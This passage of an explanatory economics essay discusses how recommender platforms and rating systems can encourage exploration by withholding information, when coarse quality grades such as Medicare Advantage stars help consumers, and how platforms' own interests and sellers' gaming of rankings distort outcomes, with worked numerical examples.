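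Under full disclosure, the second user tries B only if A is worth less than 0.4. If A is worth 0.5, nobody ever tries B, even though B has a 3/8 chance of being better.

Now suppose the platform hides A's result and recommends B whenever A was worth less than 0.8. A second user who hears "try B" knows only that A is worth between 0 and 0.8, or 0.4 on average. She expects the same from B, so she is willing to go. If A was worth more than 0.8, B can't be better, so there is no reason to try it. From the third user on, the platform recommends the better restaurant.

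The second user, who receives the recommendation, would do better with the data. Her expected payoff is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.58 under full disclosure and 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.50 with the bare recommendation. Each later user's expected payoff rises from 0.593 to 0.607, so it takes six of them to offset her loss. TSE's *Do you trust recommendations?* (2018), an interview with the economist Johannes Hörner, describes such systems as collectively better even when they put more strain on some individuals.

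The obedience constraint means the platform can make only recommendations that she is willing to follow. She could always go to A instead and get 0.50, so following a recommendation must give her at least that much on average.

A platform that cares about the average user shouldn't always push her to this limit. As Kremer and colleagues show, the best cutoff is lower when fewer users will benefit from what she learns. In the restaurant example, the best cutoffs are:

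| Users after the second | Recommend B if A was worth less than | Second user's payoff | Each later user's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure, any number | 0.40 | 0.580 | 0.593 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.578 | 0.599 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.564 | 0.604 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.526 | 0.607 |

With a cutoff of 0.8, the total gain to six later users only offsets the second user's loss. With a cutoff of 0.58, later users get more than four fifths of that gain, and the second user loses only a fifth as much. Sending a user to B is most worthwhile when A was only slightly better than B's average, because the user then loses little by going.

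The navigation app Waze faces this choice. According to Kremer and colleagues, its president admitted that it sometimes sends a driver down a route because it has no information about it. They point out that it can't do this too often without losing drivers. They also describe a case in which disclosure put an end to learning. After an Israeli court ordered the government to reveal the results of child liver transplants in public hospitals, most parents took their children abroad, even though the differences in the data were far from statistically significant, and the operations at home virtually ceased.

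### Spreading the risk over several users

In the restaurant example, the second user can do all the exploring. If the untried option is much worse on average, the platform has to divide the exploring among several users. In an example from Kremer and colleagues, option A is worth between −1 and 5 and option B between −5 and 5. Suppose the platform recommends B whenever A's value is below a cutoff, without revealing that value. The second user will follow the recommendation only if the cutoff is at most 1, because at a cutoff of 1 the A values that lead to it average 0, the same as B.

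When the third user hears "try B", there are two possible reasons. The second user may have tried B and found it better, or A may have been worth slightly more than 1, in which case the third user is the one exploring. She can't tell which, and the first possibility makes her willing to accept some risk of the second. The obedience constraint lets the platform use her to explore when A was worth up to 2.46. The fourth user will explore up to 3.57, the fifth up to 4.45 and the sixth the rest of the way. (The paper gives a cutoff of 3.23 for the third user, but its calculation leaves out the chance that the second user found B to be worse.)

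Only these five users can be the first to try B, no matter how many follow. The average loss per user, compared with a platform that could order users what to choose, therefore shrinks towards zero as the number of users grows.

Users who don't know their place in line are easier to persuade. A user who is equally likely to be anywhere in line wants what is best for the average user, as the platform does. A regular user of a site has similar interests, because they occupy different places over time. In the restaurant example with six later users, someone who occupied each place from second to eighth equally often would gain about 0.007 per visit from the best cutoff.

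Like the earlier summaries, the bare recommendation stops working if users can look up the result for A. Review sites do publish individual reviews, but Kremer and colleagues argue that TripAdvisor's users rely mostly on its rankings because there are too many reviews to read.

### Recommending a film before anyone has liked it

Che and Hörner (2017), in *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning*, apply the same idea to a single new product that most people wouldn't try unprompted. They use "spam" to mean recommendations that the evidence doesn't yet support, and work out how much of it users will tolerate.

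Suppose a new film is good with probability 0.4. A good film is worth 1 to a user, a bad one is worth nothing, and the time spent watching is worth 0.5, so nobody watches without advice. If the film is good, the platform learns this from its own research before release with probability 1/4. It never mistakes a bad film for a good one. The platform therefore learns that the film is good 10% of the time. If it recommends the film only then, each user's expected net gain is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

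Suppose that when it has no news, it recommends the film anyway to a third of the first week's users, chosen at random. A user who gets a recommendation then believes that the film is good with probability

(0.1 + 0.3 × 1/3) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3) = 0.5

which is just enough for her to watch it. If the film is good, the extra viewers give the platform a one-in-three chance of finding out. The chance of good news by the second week doubles to 20%, and so does the second week's expected payoff, from 0.05 to 0.10. The first week's users get nothing on average, so they lose 0.05. With equal audiences the policy breaks even, and it pays if more people are deciding in the second week than in the first.

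If the platform recommended the film to everyone, the advice would be worthless and nobody would watch. The platform therefore needs a way to commit to restraint, because when it has no news about the film, it may want more exploration than users will accept. Che and Hörner suggest that it can restrain itself by limiting the number of titles it recommends. If users get ten recommendations a week, whatever the platform has learned, they have some reason to trust them.

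In the full model, news can arrive at any time. The platform has to start slowly, because users know that it is unlikely to have heard anything on the day of release. When a lack of news has lowered its own belief in the film from 0.40 to 0.39, it can recommend the film to only 8% of users. When its belief has fallen to 0.30, it can recommend the film to 42%. It can do this despite being more pessimistic because users don't know that no news has arrived, and they think it increasingly likely that some has. Eventually the platform becomes so pessimistic that further trials aren't worthwhile, and it stops recommending the film.

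Independent research makes this possible. If the platform could learn only from users who follow its advice, its first recommendation could not reflect any news, so nobody would follow it. Che and Hörner cite the music service Pandora, which employs musicologists to classify songs. Public ratings are less effective than private recommendations. If the platform publicly recommended the film to only some users, everyone would realise that it had no news.

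In *Optimal Design for Social Learning*, a talk on an earlier version of the work, Hörner noted that full transparency may be best if users have different costs that the platform doesn't observe, or if users choose when to get a recommendation.

### Paying users instead

A platform could also pay people to explore. In the example with values from −5 to 5, a payment of 2 would persuade the second user to try B whatever A's value, and no later user would have to take a risk. Kremer and colleagues find that a platform with a limited budget should spend all of it on the second user.

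In *Incentivizing Exploration with Heterogeneous Value of Money*, Han, Kempe and Qiang (2018) study payments when users can see all past results, so the platform can't influence them by withholding information. If restaurant A is known to be worth 0.6 and B is worth 0.4 on average, a user needs compensation worth 0.2 to try B. But people value money differently. Suppose half value a dollar at 1 and the other half at 0.5. To make sure everyone would try B, a platform that could tell the two groups apart would pay the first $0.20 and the second $0.40, an average of $0.30, while one that couldn't would have to offer everyone $0.40.

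In Han and colleagues' model, the platform gets a signal about how much each user values money. They prove that garbling this signal never improves the performance the best policy can guarantee. Like a laboratory test, the signal reveals the same information however the platform uses it. A recommender gains by garbling what users know about the options, but would gain nothing by garbling its own information about users.

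Payments also have practical problems. Paying people to stream a film doesn't ensure that they watch it, and Che and Hörner warn that payments can attract an unrepresentative group of reviewers. Platforms rarely pay for exploration, though Amazon gives free products to selected reviewers.

### Better ratings can cost buyers money

Ratings also affect how much sellers produce and what they charge. Hopenhayn and Saeedi (2021), in *Optimal Information Disclosure and Quality Ratings*, study a competitive market in which sellers' quality is fixed and all buyers value it equally. More informative ratings move sales from worse sellers to better ones, which raises total surplus. But buyers gain only if total output rises, which depends on whether good sellers can expand as much as bad ones contract.

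Suppose a good seller's product is worth $4 more than a poor seller's. Each seller makes one unit for every dollar of the price, up to 10 units. Without ratings, each charges $10 and sells 10 units. If ratings only spread the prices to $12 and $8, the poor seller would cut output to 8 units, and the good seller, already at capacity, couldn't make the missing 2 units. The shortage pushes prices up. If each missing unit raises both prices by $1, they settle at $13 and $9, with total sales of 19 units. Compared with having no ratings, sellers gain $20.50 and buyers lose $19.50.

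If the good seller could have expanded to 12 units, total output and buyers' surplus would have stayed the same, and sellers would have received the whole gain. If good sellers could expand faster than poor ones contract, buyers would gain too. The published version, Hopenhayn and Saeedi (2023), *Optimal information disclosure and market outcomes*, confirms that better information raises total surplus. But a planner who cares more about buyers than sellers may still want to pool some sellers he could tell apart.

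A few grades achieve most of the gain from full disclosure. When sellers' output rises linearly with price and quality is spread evenly, one cutoff achieves 75% of that gain, two achieve 89% and four achieve 96%. Across several distributions of quality, Hopenhayn and Saeedi calculate that one cutoff achieves between 46% and 77%. This explains why a badge such as eBay's Top Rated Seller can work nearly as well as an exact score, but it doesn't make the badge better than the score.

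Simple averages lose much more when buyers disagree about what is good, a problem that *Beyond the Stars* (2025) examines. Suppose everyone gives one film three stars, while half of viewers give another film five and the other half give it one, so both films average three. A user who knew how people with her tastes had rated them could choose the second film if they gave it five and the first if they didn't, and would get a film worth four stars to her on average. In this example, the coarser report doesn't change incentives in a way that could make up for the lost detail.

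### Grades that raise quality

A coarse rating can help consumers more than an exact one when sellers choose their quality. Suppose an insurer has two customers who would each pay 10 for a basic plan. One values each point of quality at 1, and the other values it at 3. The insurer charges both the same price, and raising quality to q costs it q²/2.

If customers can see the exact quality, the insurer can charge 10 + q without losing the less demanding customer. Its profit, 2(10 + q) − q²/2, is highest when q = 2. The insurer ignores the more demanding customer's extra benefit because it can't charge for that benefit. The two customers together gain 4 from each extra point of quality, so the efficient quality is 4.

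Now suppose a regulator reveals only whether quality is at least 4. An insurer that falls short has no reason to provide any quality, so customers will pay only 10 for an uncertified plan. The insurer earns 20 without the certificate and 2 × 14 − 8 = 20 with it, so it is just willing to provide a quality of 4. The customers' surplus rises from 4 to 8. They also know a certified plan's exact quality, since the insurer has no reason to exceed the cutoff.

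*Quality Disclosure and Regulation* (Vatter, 2025) estimates how large this effect could be in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the American government's health insurance for retired and disabled people. About 54% of eligible people had chosen it in 2025, according to American Action Forum's *Medicare Advantage, Fee-for-Service, and the Value of Competition*. The government rates plans from one to five stars, in half-star steps. It changed the formula every year between 2009 and 2015, and Vatter used these changes to estimate how much consumers value different kinds of quality and how much each kind costs insurers to provide.

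He finds that a simpler rating would raise total welfare by 3.7 monthly premiums, and that more than half of the gain would come from better plans rather than better-informed choices. A pass/fail certificate would achieve 98% as much. The 2022 draft of Vatter's paper, whose figures differ somewhat from the published ones, shows why coarseness helps. It compares a five-grade scale with full disclosure, and gives consumers' gains over the existing stars in dollars per Medicare beneficiary per year:

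| What can change | Five grades | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers' choices | $45 | $130 |
| Choices and prices | −$37 | −$5 |
| Choices, prices and quality | $147 | $136 |

If insurers couldn't change their plans, consumers would do much better with full disclosure. Once insurers can change their prices, both full disclosure and coarse grades make consumers worse off, because insurers with good plans charge more when everyone can recognise them. Coarse grades are better for consumers only when insurers can also change the quality of their plans.

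The five-grade scale works by giving the lowest grade to every plan of low or middling quality. It would fail 62.6% of existing plans, but Vatter predicts that only 26.5% would fail after insurers responded. The threat of a failing grade matters less where competition already keeps quality up, and the advantage of coarse grades disappears at about 4.7 insurers per market. About one consumer in ten would be better off with full disclosure.

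These figures are predictions from a model, and consumers gain only about $10 a year more than they would under full disclosure. The evidence that insurers respond to the formula is more direct. *What's behind that five-star rating?*, Vatter's account of the research for Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), reports that insurers invested more when a change put them at risk of losing stars, and that they invested more in the kinds of quality that carried more weight.

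Insurers also want stars because plans with four or more get government payments that are 5%, and sometimes 10%, higher, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Employer Plans in Medicare Advantage*. *Subsidy Design, Price Setting, and Quality Provision* uses data from 2010 to 2017 and finds that tying subsidies to quality raised both quality and welfare. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, is more critical in its *CY27 MA Part D Proposed Rule Comments* on Medicare's rules for 2027. It puts the bonuses at nearly $13 billion in 2025, up from $3 billion in 2015, and argues that insurers "teach to the test" by concentrating on whatever is easiest to improve.

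### When the platform has its own interests

The models described so far assume that recommenders are designed to do what is best for users. Che and Hörner consider this assumption reasonable for a subscription service, which earns more when users value it more, but acknowledge that a platform that advertisers pay for each view may recommend too much.

In the film example, such a platform would recommend the film as often as users would tolerate. In the first week, it would again recommend the film to a third of users when it had no news. In the second week, it could use what it had learned to help people, but it would instead recommend the film to half of users even without news, the most they would accept. The second week's users would see their expected payoff fall from 0.10 to 0. The first week's users would have taken a risk to produce information, and the platform would have used all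 of that information's value to sell more views.

Users who understand the policy can't do worse on average than they would with no advice, but users who take every recommendation at face value can. The platform's main reason for restraint is that disappointed users may leave, which matters less if they have nowhere else to go.

A seller that recommends its own products has a similar conflict. In *Inflated Recommendations*, Peitz and Sobolev (2025) study a monopolist that makes personalised recommendations to consumers with different tastes, and identify conditions under which these recommendations reduce welfare. From the outside, an inflated recommendation looks the same as one meant to encourage exploration. Their timing could help tell them apart, because a platform should stop encouraging exploration once it has learned enough, whereas one that profits from each sale has no reason to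 stop inflating its recommendations.

Platforms that charge sellers, like fee-charging certifiers, may also prefer ratings that discourage effort. In an example from Saeedi and Shourideh (2020), in *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard*, half of sellers find quality cheap to produce and half find it expensive. Sellers choose how much effort to make, which equals their average quality on a scale from 0 to 1. Buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth, and the platform charges every seller the same fee:

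| Rating | Effort, high-cost sellers | Effort, low-cost sellers | Platform's fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.250 |
| Exact up to 0.353, one grade above | 0.458 | 0.59 | 0.259 |

Merging the higher scores lets high-cost sellers share in the reputation of low-cost ones, so the platform can charge them more without losing them. Its revenue rises by less than 4%, while average quality falls from 0.65 to 0.52. Buyers break even under both ratings. The loss falls on the low-cost sellers, whose payoff after the fee drops from 0.15 to about 0.10. Vatter's regulator also merges grades, but it does so to make sellers work harder.

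### When sellers and creators know the ranking rule

Writers, musicians and video makers depend on rankings as much as insurers depend on star ratings, and when they know the ranking formula, they can direct their effort toward what it rewards. Even if all of that effort improves their work, it may not improve the qualities users care about most.

Suppose a video maker can improve her explanations by x and her pictures by y, at a total cost of x² + y². Viewers value these improvements at 3x + y, but the site ranks videos by x + y. If she is willing to spend 10, she gets the highest rank by setting both to 2.24, which is worth 8.9 to viewers. If the site used viewers' own weights, she would choose x = 3 and y = 1, which costs the same and is worth 10. Publishing finer ranks under the old formula wouldn't help, because she would still improve both equally.

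Vatter finds the same problem in Medicare Advantage, where insurers provided too much of two of the five kinds of quality and the rating formula gave good medical results less weight than consumers would. Choosing better cutoffs while keeping the government's weights would raise total welfare by $258 per beneficiary a year, compared with $669 if the weights changed too. The number of grades matters less than the cutoffs or the weights.

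Some sellers raise their scores without improving quality. SIEPR cites Columbia University, which dropped from second to eighteenth in a national ranking after misrepresenting its data, and California's 2021 lawsuit against a nursing home chain for manipulating its ratings. Vatter's model leaves out such manipulation. Including it would make his sharp cutoffs less attractive.

Suppose a badge for scoring at least 90 is worth $10 to a seller, and faking d points costs d² dollars. Every seller less than about 3.2 points short of 90 will fake the difference. If the chance of a badge instead rose steadily from zero at a score of 80 to certainty at 100, an extra point would be worth 50 cents on average, and a seller in that range would fake a quarter of a point. With sellers' scores spread evenly, total spending on faking would fall by almost nine tenths, even if the badge were still worth $10,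 but the badge would be less accurate.

Saeedi and Shourideh prove a general version of this result. When sellers can't manipulate their scores, the best rating for the platform has no randomness and alternates between ranges of scores that it reports exactly and ranges that it merges. When sellers can manipulate their scores, the best rating includes some noise, so that the expected price never jumps as the score rises.

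Platforms can also hide part of their ranking rule from sellers. Saeedi and Shourideh describe an experiment by Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis (2015), in which eBay ranked search results partly by a measure of quality that sellers didn't know about. This improved eBay's reputation system. But sellers can't adapt to a measure they don't know about, so the experiment doesn't show how well the measure would work once they found out.

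Creators can also exploit recommendations made for exploration. New work needs an audience before anyone can tell whether it is good, and Che and Hörner note that search engines tend to neglect new pages because people have not yet visited them. One proposed remedy is to randomly shuffle results so that new pages sometimes appear near the top. But if creators know that new work gets such a trial, some may upload a lot of poor work to collect the views. In the film example, suppose this lowered the share of good films from 40% to 30%. The platform could then recommend an unproven film to only 16% of users instead of 33%, and good new films would take longer to find their audience.
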